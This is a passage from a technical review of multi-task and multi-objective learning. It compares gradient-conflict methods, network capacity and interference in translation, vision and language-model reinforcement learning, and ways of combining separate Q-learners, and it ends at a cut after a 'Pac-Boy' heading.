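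Kurin and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that specialised methods seemed to help because they act as regularisers. When the researchers removed all regularisation on CelebA, the plain sum began to overfit earlier than the other methods, but it matched them when stopped early. The plain sum and most of the specialised methods also drove the training loss on all 40 attributes towards its lowest possible value, so conflict was not preventing the network from fitting them. GradDrop randomly deletes gradient entries whose signs disagree across tasks, but deleting entries regardless of sign worked about as well. Kurin and colleagues accept that the plain sum may fail in settings they didn't test.

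### What a full search of the weights found

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, searched more thoroughly for good settings of the weighted sum. They trained small networks to translate English into two languages at once, starting with French and Chinese. They set the weights by varying the share of French examples across nine values from 10% to 90%, and tried six learning rates (step sizes) at each value, for a total of 54 models per language pair. They tried the same learning rates for PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods, with the same batch size and number of updates.

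On French and Chinese, every specialised method ended up on the same trade-off front as the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights the methods chose barely changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. On French and Romanian, putting about 30% of the weight on one language and 70% on the other gave the best results for both on new text. The specialised methods stayed close to equal weights and did clearly worse. There was far less Romanian data than French, so the main difficulty was overfitting on Romanian.

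These results partly contradict those of Kurin and colleagues, who found equal weights good enough. On street scenes, where one task's loss is about ten times the other's, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. But both studies found that the gradient methods achieved nothing that ordinary training couldn't.

Published error rates for the same methods on CelebA differ enough to change which method looks better. Xin and colleagues found that one paper reported 9.62% for the weighted sum and 8.25% for MGDA, while another reported 8.71% and 10.82%. Their own measurements were 9.23% and 9.53%. They suspect that the baselines were poorly tuned, and noticed that many published figures looked more like scores on the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings, than scores on the final test data.

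They also measured how much the choice of learning rates matters. Many researchers try only three, each ten times the last. Shifting all three up or down changed the best result by six to seven times as much as rerunning one setting with different random seeds. A gain can therefore come entirely from the choice of learning rates, even when a paper reports several runs and small error bars.

Searching for weights takes a lot of computation, an objection Sener and Koltun raised against weighted sums from the start. In the translation experiments, calculating separate gradients for a specialised method cut training speed from about 12 updates per second to 5, but 54 ordinary runs still took nearly four times as long as six runs of that method. The longer search gives the developer a range of trade-offs instead of one. But nobody can search nine levels of every weight when there are 40 objectives.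 Xin and colleagues say their own search takes too much computation for normal use. They suggest better ways of searching, and show that using the extra computation on a larger network improved results in both languages.

Neither study tested CAGrad, but *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) did, on images that combine a digit with an item of clothing. CAGrad scored 97.47% and 88.85% on the two tasks, compared with 97.42% and 88.82% for ordinary joint training.

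A larger gap in this evidence is that most of these benchmarks involve tasks that differ without really conflicting. For example, a network can correctly label a face as both smiling and wearing glasses. Xin and colleagues also tested only supervised learning, where every example has a correct answer. Language models that must be both brief and thorough, or both helpful and harmless, are a harder test.

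### Gradient methods in language models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to this problem in a method called RACO. RACO builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate model to score them. Each objective has its own preferences and so its own loss. In one dataset of 92,858 pairs of summaries, human raters judged quality, and the shorter summary always counted as more concise. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of the pairs, and in those pairs the two objectives required opposite changes to the model.

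RACO replaces CAGrad's average gradient with a weighted one, g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ, using weights set by the user. CAGrad then adds a correction, which is a mixture of the gradients with coefficients pᵢ. With unequal weights, this correction tended to favour the lower-weighted objective too much, so RACO limits each coefficient to min(pᵢ, wᵢ). If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, the second coefficient drops to 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that training still converges to a stationary point of the weighted loss.

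They compared RACO with another method, AMoPO, and with ordinary training on the weighted loss, which used the same five pairs of weights as RACO. On summaries, RACO had the best Pareto front with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama and a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

The results on safety were less clear. GPT-5.1 compared the models' answers to sensitive requests, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons against each rival on each of four models. With equal weights, three of the eight results were below 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, where a difference of ten points from 50% could be chance. RACO also has a setting, c, that the researchers tuned separately for different models. The comparison is still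 much fairer than most, because the weighted baseline produced a full front of its own.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied PCGrad to reinforcement learning in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. Despite its name, the method keeps a single shared network. It applies PCGrad separately within each block of the transformer, the standard language-model architecture, so a conflict in one block doesn't change the updates in the others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat, with two passes through the data for each.

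Averaged over 11 benchmarks, plain mixing of the two kinds of data scored 25.9 on Llama and 40.4 on Qwen. Applying PCGrad to the whole network raised these scores to 30.1 and 44.2, and applying it block by block raised them to 30.2 and 44.9. With two objectives, most of the gain came from whole-network PCGrad. Treating blocks separately mattered more when the researchers added instruction following as a third objective. On Llama, plain mixing then scored 27.3, whole-network PCGrad 30.3 and the block-by-block version 32.6.

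The gains were uneven. On Qwen, one chat benchmark rose from 26.2 to 59.3, which accounts for about 3.0 of the 4.5 points in the average gain, while mathematics rose by only 1.1 points. The main comparison used equal amounts of both kinds of data and no tuned loss weights. In a separate test on Qwen, Cai and colleagues tried plain mixing with 10%, 50% and 90% mathematics, and even the 90% mixture did worse on mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics. But they tried only three mixtures, far fewer than the 54 models in the translation study, so a well-tuned mixture might close much of the gap.

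*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in MGDA. MGDA uses the shortest mixture of the gradients, so it gives most weight to the shortest gradient, which may belong to an objective that needs little more work. If g₁ in the earlier example shrinks to (0.1, 0), MGDA puts 95% of the weight on it, and progress on the second objective falls from 0.2 to less than 0.005. The paper's method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length or its squared length. To save memory, it calculates the weights using only the last layer's gradients.

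Mistral-7B was trained to be helpful and harmless, with a separate learned score for each. Training on helpfulness alone gave scores of 9.52 for helpfulness and −11.77 for harmlessness, and training on harmlessness alone gave −7.21 and 13.05. Training on both objectives gave 7.34 and 5.94 with MGDA, and 7.48 and 7.92 with GAPO. The same scoring models supplied the training rewards and these test scores, which may inflate the results for all the trained models, but GPT-4o also rated GAPO highly on both objectives.

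A second version of GAPO lets the user set weights, and Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary weighted reward at four settings. GAPO was generally better when helpfulness had 40% or 60% of the weight, and the ordinary weighted reward was slightly better at 20% and 80%. This version of GAPO adds up the rescaled gradients with fixed weights and does nothing special when they conflict, so its advantage comes from putting the gradients on the same scale.

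Companies are also trying these methods on their own data. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, trained Qwen3-8B to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages. Their method ranks the objectives and removes from each objective's gradient the parts that overlap with the gradients of higher-priority objectives. It scored 94.11% on completeness, 10.53 points higher than a standard method that sums the rewards. But it also smooths the rewards and limits the size of updates, so this comparison does not isolate the gradient step's contribution. The main baselines were two standard training methods, with no search over weights.

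Of these four studies, only RACO and the second version of GAPO include a direct comparison with a range of weights, and GAPO's advantage disappeared at the extremes. RACO is the best evidence that handling conflict explicitly can help when objectives really compete. Nobody has yet tuned the weighted baseline in such a setting the way Xin and colleagues did in translation.

### What separate parameters change

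Giving each objective its own parameters removes gradient conflict completely. If the first module's gradient is g₁ and the second's is g₂, their gradients over the whole system are (g₁, 0) and (0, g₂). Their inner product is zero, and training one module doesn't affect the other. A developer can also keep one network and confine each objective to its own subspace or small set of added weights.

Separating a few layers is often enough. Gradient surgery aims to limit the damage from conflicts, not prevent them, and Shi and colleagues found that it hardly reduced how often they occurred. Their own method trains a shared network for a while, counts the conflicts in each layer, gives each task its own copy of the layers with the most, and starts training again. On the digit and clothing images, this increased the network's size by only 1.4%. Accuracy rose from 97.42% to 98.13% on one task and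 from 88.82% to 89.26% on the other. Two completely separate networks did slightly better, with 98.37% and 89.63%, but together were twice the size of the original.

With complete separation, each network also loses anything it could have learned from the other tasks. Yu and colleagues divided a set of photographs into 20 classification tasks. Separate networks averaged 67.7% accuracy, and a single network with PCGrad reached 71%. A routing network, which learns a path through a set of modules for each task, reached 74.7%. Applying PCGrad to the parameters that its paths shared raised this to 77.5%, so routing and PCGrad can work together.

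In all these image tests, each task has its own output. The network can name the digit and the item of clothing separately, so nothing has to choose between them. The food-and-water agent, however, can make only one move at a time. Separate parameters prevent gradient conflict between its modules during training, but the modules can still disagree about whether to go left or right, so an arbiter has to settle each choice. An assistant likewise has to give one answer to a dangerous request, even if it learned to be helpful and harmless separately.

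## Does a larger shared network outgrow the conflict?

A developer can enlarge the shared network instead of splitting it. This can help when the objectives compete for capacity, but not when their requirements contradict each other.

### Two kinds of conflict

Suppose a linear network takes two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1, and has a separate output for each of two tasks. The first task is to reproduce x₁ and the second is to reproduce x₂. With only one hidden unit, both outputs must depend on a single mixture of the inputs, cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂. The lowest squared error is then sin² θ on the first task and cos² θ on the second. These add to 1, so reducing one error raises the other by the same amount. With a second hidden unit, both errors can be zero.

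Suppose two objectives share one output, and for the same input the target is 0 under one objective and 1 under the other. If the network outputs p, the squared errors are p² and (1 − p)². With equal weights, the best output is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 on each objective, regardless of the network's size.

Adding information to the input can sometimes remove the conflict. "The cat is asleep" has different translations in French and Spanish, so a network that learns both without being told the target language is trained to give two different outputs for the same input. Translation models solve this by adding a tag that names the language, and the two tasks then compete only for capacity. A tag cannot remove the conflict for the food-and-water agent, which needs both resources at once, or for an assistant when the same answer rates differently on two objectives.

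### When weights miss the balanced outcome

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows how a network that is too small limits a weighted objective. In the linear networks it studies, k tasks share a layer of q units, and each task has its own output. If q is at least k, every task can reach its own lowest loss at the same time, so the Pareto front shrinks to a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. The paper adds that this also holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough.

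If q is smaller than k, the front can have dents, like the one that kept weighted sums from selecting the middle policy in the (10, 0), (4, 4), (0, 10) example. Suppose three tasks share one unit, and the ideal predictions for any two tasks have a correlation of −0.2. One setting of the unit explains 36% of the variation in every task, and no other setting improves one task without worsening another. For each task, another setting explains 80% of the variation in that task and 20% in each of the other two. At least one task has a third or more of the total weight, and the setting that favours that task has a weighted score of at least 0.2 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.4. The balanced setting always scores 0.36, so no choice of weights makes it the best.

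For q = 1, Hu and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that weights can reach the whole front only if flipping the signs of some ideal predictions can remove every negative correlation. In the example, flipping one prediction makes its correlations with the other two positive, but those two are still negatively correlated with each other. The condition must hold for every pair, so it quickly becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows. They prove a similar result for q = k − 1 and leave open the sizes in between.

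Hu and colleagues also tested this on real data, using a network with one hidden unit to predict three of the torques in a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random sets of task weights, and the results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA, which looks for updates that improve every task, found more balanced solutions. This is an advantage over weighting, but they chose tasks that violate their condition, and by their theory, three hidden units would have removed the trade-off. The theory doesn't extend to the nonlinear networks in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, where tuned weights worked well, and Hu and colleagues call for a new theory to explain that success.

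### Why small networks lose rare tasks

A language model learns a huge number of tasks, some of which rarely appear in its training text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens to these rare tasks in a simplified linear network. Such a network with N units ends up keeping the N most useful features, where usefulness is a feature's importance to a task multiplied by how often the task appears.

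For example, suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and depends on three features with importances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A rare task makes up the other 10% and depends on one feature with an importance of 1. The common task's features score 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09, and the rare task's feature scores 0.1. A network with two units uses both for the common task, however long it trains, but a network with three units learns the rare task too.

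During training, a small network learns a little about the rare task from each example, then loses it as updates from common tasks overwrite the same parameters. A larger network soon learns the common tasks well enough that their gradients become small, so it keeps what it learned about the rare task until its next example.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. In one test, 100 examples appeared every 100 batches. The researchers took the neurons most involved in the task and measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the task. With 20 million parameters, the cosine averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch (±0.09), so ordinary text kept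 disturbing these neurons. With 1 billion parameters, it was close to zero (±0.02).

Huang and colleagues point out that showing the model more examples of the rare task may be a more efficient remedy than using a bigger network.

### From interference to positive transfer

Completely separate networks give up positive transfer, the benefit of learning from each other's tasks. In translation, a shared network can go from interference to positive transfer as it grows.

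*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) compares models that translate English into several languages with models that translate it into only one. In one comparison, 15.2 million Spanish sentence pairs made up about 20% of the data. Shared models with 11 million and 44 million parameters translated into Spanish much worse than their Spanish-only counterparts. This interference was gone at 176 million parameters, and at 704 million the shared model was clearly better. With a quarter as much Spanish data and 32 times as much data from other languages, the largest shared model's loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than with Spanish alone.

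Early work treated languages as competitors for a fixed stock of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, for instance, a 2023 paper, estimated how many parameters effectively serve each language pair, and used this to predict the trade-off between languages at any model size. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put competition and transfer into one formula, based on 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For K languages, N parameters and D tokens of text per language, the loss on each language is roughly

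L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β.

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α and β are constants, and the estimates for the other two exponents are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, a model must be larger to cover more languages. Each language then needs less text of its own, as the negative ψ indicates, because text in the other languages also helps.

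To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language. That multiplies the training computation by about 3.8. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would multiply it by 4. Sharing therefore saves very little training computation. It cuts total stored parameters by almost two thirds, but processing each token takes about 1.4 times as much computation as it would in one of the separate models.

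Even large models don't benefit from every combination of languages. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages and scored how much each language helped the other. A score of zero means the two-language model needs twice as much text as a one-language model to reach the same loss, as we would expect if the second language neither helped nor hurt. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A.

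*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, in principle, the space in which a model represents meaning only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. In its experiments, quality still fell as languages were added, and how much it fell depended on data, computation and the method of evaluation.

### Which tasks to share

A developer can choose options between one network for everything and one network per task. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on 3.9 million indoor images to do five tasks: label objects, estimate depth, estimate which way each surface faces, find distinctive points and find edges. They compared each two-task network with two single-task networks that each used half as much computation per image.

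With small networks of about 4 million parameters, sharing made results 1.15% worse on average. With networks of 16.5 million parameters, it made them 13.54% better, but a few very large gains account for most of that change, such as an 89% improvement in finding distinctive points. Sharing helped in 11 of the 20 comparisons with small networks and 12 of the 20 with large ones, and the median gain was about 1.4% at both sizes. How well a pairing worked at one size was almost unrelated to how well it worked at the other (the correlation was 0.08), so developers may not be able to use tests on small networks to decide which tasks to separate in a large one.

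The result also depended on the computation budget. A small network trained on all five tasks had a 19% higher loss than five single-task networks of the same size, which together used five times the computation. When the single-task networks split the shared network's budget among them, the shared network was 0.34% better.

Learning surface directions alongside other tasks almost always improved those tasks, but usually made the surface predictions worse. One of the best designs took advantage of this by using one network for objects, depth and surfaces, another for distinctive points, edges and surfaces, and a third, which used less computation, for surfaces alone. The system took its surface predictions only from the third network, and the other two learned surfaces just to improve their other tasks. In all four settings that Standley and colleagues tested, the best grouping beat both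 the all-in-one network and the fully separate networks. With small networks, it did so using half the computation of five full-sized single-task networks.

This is the best evidence here for partial separation, but finding the groups meant training 36 networks. The researchers also gave every loss the same weight and didn't search for better training settings, so tuning might have prevented some of the harm from sharing. In a second set of tasks, four of which were closely related, a single network for all the tasks performed almost as well as the best grouping.

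### How poor balance can look like conflict

A shared model can do worse on a task simply because it gets too little practice. In Shaham and colleagues' translation data, English–Czech has 51.8 million sentence pairs and English–Gujarati has 156,000, about 332 times fewer. To keep small languages from disappearing in the mixture, developers usually draw examples from each language in proportion to

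(share of the data)^(1/T),

where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the model sees 332 Czech examples for every Gujarati one. At T = 5, the usual setting in earlier work, the ratio is 332^(1/5), or about 3.2.

At T = 5, the shared model therefore trains on far less Czech than its share of the data would suggest, and it repeats the same Gujarati sentences many times. If it translates Czech worse than a Czech-only model, a researcher might conclude that the languages conflict. Shaham and colleagues tried several temperatures and found that T = 1 or 2 was often better for both common and rare languages in their two larger model sizes. They suggest that poor settings may explain earlier reports of severe interference. The similarity of the languages made little difference when data was plentiful, and the number of languages sharing a fixed amount of data also had little effect.

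Training on equal numbers of examples from each task doesn't guarantee that the tasks influence a shared network equally. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others during reinforcement learning, and so dominate the shared updates. Tasks with large gradients didn't necessarily improve more, and some improved much less. A task with small gradients can therefore fall behind even if its gradients never oppose those of other tasks. If a comparison tests only one mixture and doesn't adjust the task weights, its results can't show whether a task fell behind because of this imbalance or because of real conflict.

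### Size in reinforcement learning

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain network with three specialised designs on the ten-task and fifty-task versions of Meta-World, a robot-control benchmark. One design routes each task through different modules, one builds each task's parameters from a shared set, and one uses a mixture of experts. When the researchers widened the plain network to about the same number of parameters as each specialised design, it matched or beat all three. They left out extra training techniques that came with two of the designs, so the result applies only to the architectures.

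Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the part that estimates values. Shrinking the policy network hardly mattered as long as the critic stayed large. The largest networks tended to lose their ability to keep learning when trained on few tasks, but less so when trained on many. However, *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which extra capacity alone did not improve performance.

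Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning in several domains, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports little apparent interference from training on a uniform mixture of six domains. Training in other domains also improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but helped little in logic, simulation and tables.

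*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint and separate training. The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on worked examples. They trained one copy on five domains at once and five other copies on one domain each. They then combined the five single-domain copies by distillation, which trains a single model to imitate them.

| Model | Average on nine benchmarks | GPU hours of further training | Score for judging its own reasoning |
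|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.0 | none | 83.3 |
| Joint training | 61.2 | 10,051 | 58.1 |
| Separate experts, then distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 | 81.0 |

Joint training did almost as well for 58% of the cost. The jointly trained model also beat the mathematics expert on a mathematics competition, 81.2 to 77.7, so training on the other domains seems to have helped. But it had become much worse at checking whether its own reasoning led to a correct answer, a loss that ordinary benchmarks would not have shown.

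Several studies of similarly small models found more interference. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored lower on mathematics, chat and instruction following when trained jointly on four domains than when trained on a single domain. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained the same model on one domain after another, and the model's instruction-following score fell from 38.6 to 36.7 as it learned chat and mathematics. However, the paper's own method, which also produces a single model, scored 62.9 on mathematics, compared with 61.7 for training on mathematics alone.

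To investigate the cause, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.49 after the second stage and 57.66 by the end. Joint training also left mathematics below the level of a mathematics-only expert. During joint training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering opposed each other in some parts of the network, but they were close to perpendicular over the whole model, so a check for overall gradient conflict would have found no problem.

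A short extra round of mathematics training then brought the score back to 66.04 with little change in the other domains. The network could therefore hold all four skills, and the order of training had caused most of the loss. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that the effect of one domain on another depends on which is trained first.

None of these experiments shows that interference in reinforcement learning shrinks as language models grow, and one result suggests the opposite. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), learning to solve some problems made models worse at others, and the effect was more severe in a 7-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than a 1.5-billion-parameter one when each had many attempts.

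Some developers now train specialist models separately but deploy a single network. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, then distilling them into one model. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with four specialists, because joint training has to reconcile competing updates and training on one domain at a time makes the result depend on the order of the domains. Where the distilled network keeps the specialists' skills, a shared network had enough capacity and the problem was in the training. But *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that distillation also gives some domains more influence than others, because their answers are longer or because the student starts further behind the specialist.

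## What goes wrong when separate learners' values are added up?

In reinforcement learning, an arbiter usually combines its modules' outputs by adding up their Q-values, as in the food-and-water agent. The reward has several parts, r = Σ wⱼrⱼ, with one learner for each. In state x, the arbiter takes the action a with the highest total,

Q_Σ(x, a) = Σ wⱼQⱼ(x, a).

The idea goes back at least to *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* (1997), in which Singh and Cohn started from tasks with known solutions and looked for a good way to do them in parallel. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars gave each learner its own reward and learning process, and used an arbiter to sum the learners' values. All the learners can train on the same experience, so the design doesn't need extra data.

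The sum of the learners' values matches a single network's Q-value if every learner evaluates the whole system's policy, but the most common way of training them doesn't meet this condition.

### The sum of the maxima

Q-learning, a standard training method, moves a learner's values towards

Qⱼ(x, a) = E[rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(x′, a′)],

where x′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The value of an action therefore includes the best possible follow-up for that learner. This is correct if the learner will choose the next action. Here the arbiter chooses it, and has to choose the same one for every learner. Adding up the learners' equations gives

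Q_Σ(x, a) = E[r + γ Σ wⱼ max Qⱼ(x′, a′)].

For a system that takes one action at a time, the last term should be γ max Σ wⱼQⱼ(x′, a′), with the maximum outside the sum. With positive weights, the sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every learner. Suppose one learner values left at 1 and right at 0, and another values left at 0 and right at 1. The maxima add up to 2, but the agent gets 1 whichever way it goes. Adding the maxima therefore overestimates the value of states in which the learners disagree about the best action.

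*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls this egocentric planning and shows that it can stop an agent from doing anything. In the paper's example, the agent can go to one goal, go to another, or wait. Reaching either goal ends the episode, so it can reach only one. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first learner values its own goal at 1, the other goal at 0 and waiting at 0.9, because it could still collect its reward one step later. The second learner also values waiting at 0.9, but its values for the two goals are reversed. The total is 1 for each goal and 1.8 for waiting, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it keeps waiting forever. The correct value of waiting for one step is 0.9, because the agent can reach only one goal afterwards.

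Waiting has the highest summed value when 2γ > 1, or γ > 0.5. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂, the threshold for γ is the larger reward divided by r₁ + r₂. It rises as the rewards become less equal, reaching 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1, so the trap is easiest to fall into when the two objectives matter about equally.

More training doesn't help, because each learner's values are already exact for its own objective. A better way of breaking ties doesn't help either, because the agent strictly prefers a third option that achieves nothing. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't choose. The comparison is inexact because the donkey is stuck between two equal options.

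They call a state an attractor if

max Σ wⱼQⱼ(x, a) < γ Σ wⱼ max Qⱼ(x, a).

The left side is the highest total among the available actions, and the right side is the total the learners would give to staying put for one step. An agent can get stuck even without a "wait" action, because it can wander around a group of attractors without ever finishing anything.

### When the trap cannot occur

Navigation tasks have attractors too. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has a wall to its south and a fruit two moves away to its north, east and west. If each fruit is worth 1, moving north brings the agent closer to one fruit and further from the other two, for a total value of γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall delays all three fruits by one step, for a total of 3γ². At γ = 0.9 the totals are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. At γ = 0.4 they are 0.53 and 0.48, so it moves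 toward a fruit. The threshold is again γ = 0.5.

Laroche and colleagues prove that two kinds of task have no attractors. In the first, no action is worse for any learner than losing one turn. This can be true in scheduling, where each learner is responsible for one job and time spent on another job only delays its own. It isn't true in navigation, where a step away from a fruit is worse than standing still, or in tasks like the two-goal example, where achieving one goal rules out the other.

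The second kind covers many navigation tasks. Every action must have a predictable result that the agent can undo, no reward can be negative, and γ can be at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. The learners can be grouped by the action they prefer. Let V be the total value for the group with the highest total, and W the total for all the others. If the agent takes the first group's action, that group isn't delayed, and the others are delayed by at most two steps because the agent can turn back. The total is then at least V + γ²W. Standing still delays everyone by one step, for a total of γV + γW. Acting is therefore at least as good if V ≥ γW. There are at most n − 1 other groups, none with a total above V, so W ≤ (n − 1)V and the condition holds whenever γ ≤ 1/(n − 1).

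With four moves, the limit on γ is 1/3. In a maze where the agent can stand still only by bumping into a wall, standing still uses one of the four moves, so the agent can't get stuck as long as γ is at most 1/2.

Lowering γ avoids the trap, but an agent with γ = 1/3 can hardly plan ahead. The guarantee is also weak, because an agent without attractors keeps making progress on something but may do so very inefficiently.

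### Learning the values of the arbiter's policy

Russell and Zimdars fixed the error by changing the learning rule. Sarsa, another standard method, replaces the learner's best next action with the one the agent actually takes. If f(x′) is the arbiter's choice in the next state, each learner's equation becomes

Qⱼ(x, a) = E[rⱼ + γQⱼ(x′, f(x′))].

Every learner now evaluates the same next action, so the values add up correctly:

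Q_Σ(x, a) = E[r + γQ_Σ(x′, f(x′))].

The arbiter always picks the action with the highest total, so the last term is γ max Q_Σ(x′, a′), as it would be for a single learner trained on the whole reward. The system then finds the best policy for the summed reward, though no individual learner chooses the actions. Russell and Zimdars call this design Q-decomposition. It is equivalent to GM-Sarsa, which Sprague and Ballard also published in 2003, as Simpkins and Isbell (2019) note in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*.

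In the two-goal example, suppose the arbiter would go to the first goal at the next step. The first learner still values waiting at 0.9, but the second now values it at 0, because the agent will never reach that learner's goal. Waiting is worth 0.9 in total, which is less than the 1 for either goal, so the agent goes to a goal instead of waiting.

Laroche and colleagues call this empathic planning, and prove that it leads to the best overall policy if every learner sees the full state. That condition removes much of the advantage of separate learners. In the fruit-collecting task, each learner could otherwise ignore the other fruits. But the arbiter's next move depends on all the fruits, so a learner that ignores the others can't predict that move and has to use an estimate. The proof then no longer applies, and training may fail to settle, though Laroche and colleagues never saw this happen.

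With the full state, Q-decomposition recovers the same policy that a single network would be trained to find, so it can help only by making learning easier.

### Assuming random actions

A learner can also avoid predicting the arbiter by assuming that all later actions are random:

Qⱼ(x, a) = E[rⱼ + (γ/n) Σ Qⱼ(x′, a′)],

where the sum is over the n possible next actions. Laroche and colleagues call this agnostic planning. It replaces the maximum with an average, so the total is exactly the value of acting at random under the whole reward, and attractors disappear.

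| Assumption about later actions | Either goal | Waiting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner's own best (egocentric) | 1 | 1.8 | Waits forever |
| Random (agnostic) | 1 | 0.86 | Takes a goal |
| The arbiter's choice (empathic) | 1 | 0.9 | Takes a goal |

In agnostic planning, each learner needs to see only enough of the state to predict what will happen next in its own part of the task, and training then settles on fixed values. But these values assume that the agent will act at random, which it won't. Using them to choose the best action guarantees only that the agent does better than random, and near danger its policy can be far from the best one. For example, the agent will avoid a narrow bridge because random steps would probably make it fall off.

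Egocentric planning is also guaranteed to converge under the same condition when learners ignore most of the state. But both methods with this guarantee learn the wrong values, and the method designed to learn the right ones is no longer guaranteed to converge.

### Correcting the sum afterwards

Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the sum is wrong and train another network to correct it:

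Q(s, a) ≈ Σ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) + δ(s, a).

Each Qᵢ comes from a learner trained alone on a small version of the problem, with its own partial view sᵢ. These learners then stay fixed while the correction δ, which sees the full state s, trains on the whole task's reward. If the sum is already right, δ only has to learn to output zero, but if the sum is useless, learning δ is as hard as solving the whole task from scratch. Bouton and colleagues don't guarantee that training will succeed, and they warn that the correction can get stuck at a poor solution. Because the correction starts out random, it can also make the agent worse at first.

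One test of the correction used a fishery with ten boats, each with its own region. A commissioner assigns each boat one of four shares of its local fish, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint decisions. A learner trained on one boat alone ignores the breeding stock that the other boats rely on. Summing ten copies of its values gave a score of 12.62, hardly better than always letting every boat catch 30% of its fish (12.47). The correction raised the score to 13.9. Ten networks trained from the start on the full state and the shared reward reached 13.7 with the same total of 160,000 samples. A single network with an output for every joint decision was impractical, so this experiment doesn't compare modules with a monolithic model.

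In Bouton and colleagues' second task, a simulated car had to pass a crosswalk partly hidden by an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians. One learner, trained to avoid a single pedestrian, supplied the values for every pedestrian. They also tried an arbiter that uses only the lowest of these values for each action, which gives priority to the pedestrian in most danger. The table gives the average crossing time of the fastest policy that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

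| Method | Crossing time |
|---|---|
| Single deep Q-network | 10.70 s |
| Sum of values | 10.06 s |
| Sum with correction | 9.84 s |
| Lowest value | 9.65 s |
| Lowest value with correction | 8.38 s |

Changing the arbiter's rule from the sum to the lowest value saved more time than correcting the sum did. All methods had a million samples and a search over settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair on data and tuning, although the corrected systems use two networks and the baseline uses one. In another test, which varied the amount of training data, the corrected agents were far ahead when data was scarce, but all the methods came close to the best possible performance as the data increased. The modules' advantage in this task was therefore mostly that they learned faster.

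### Pac-Boy

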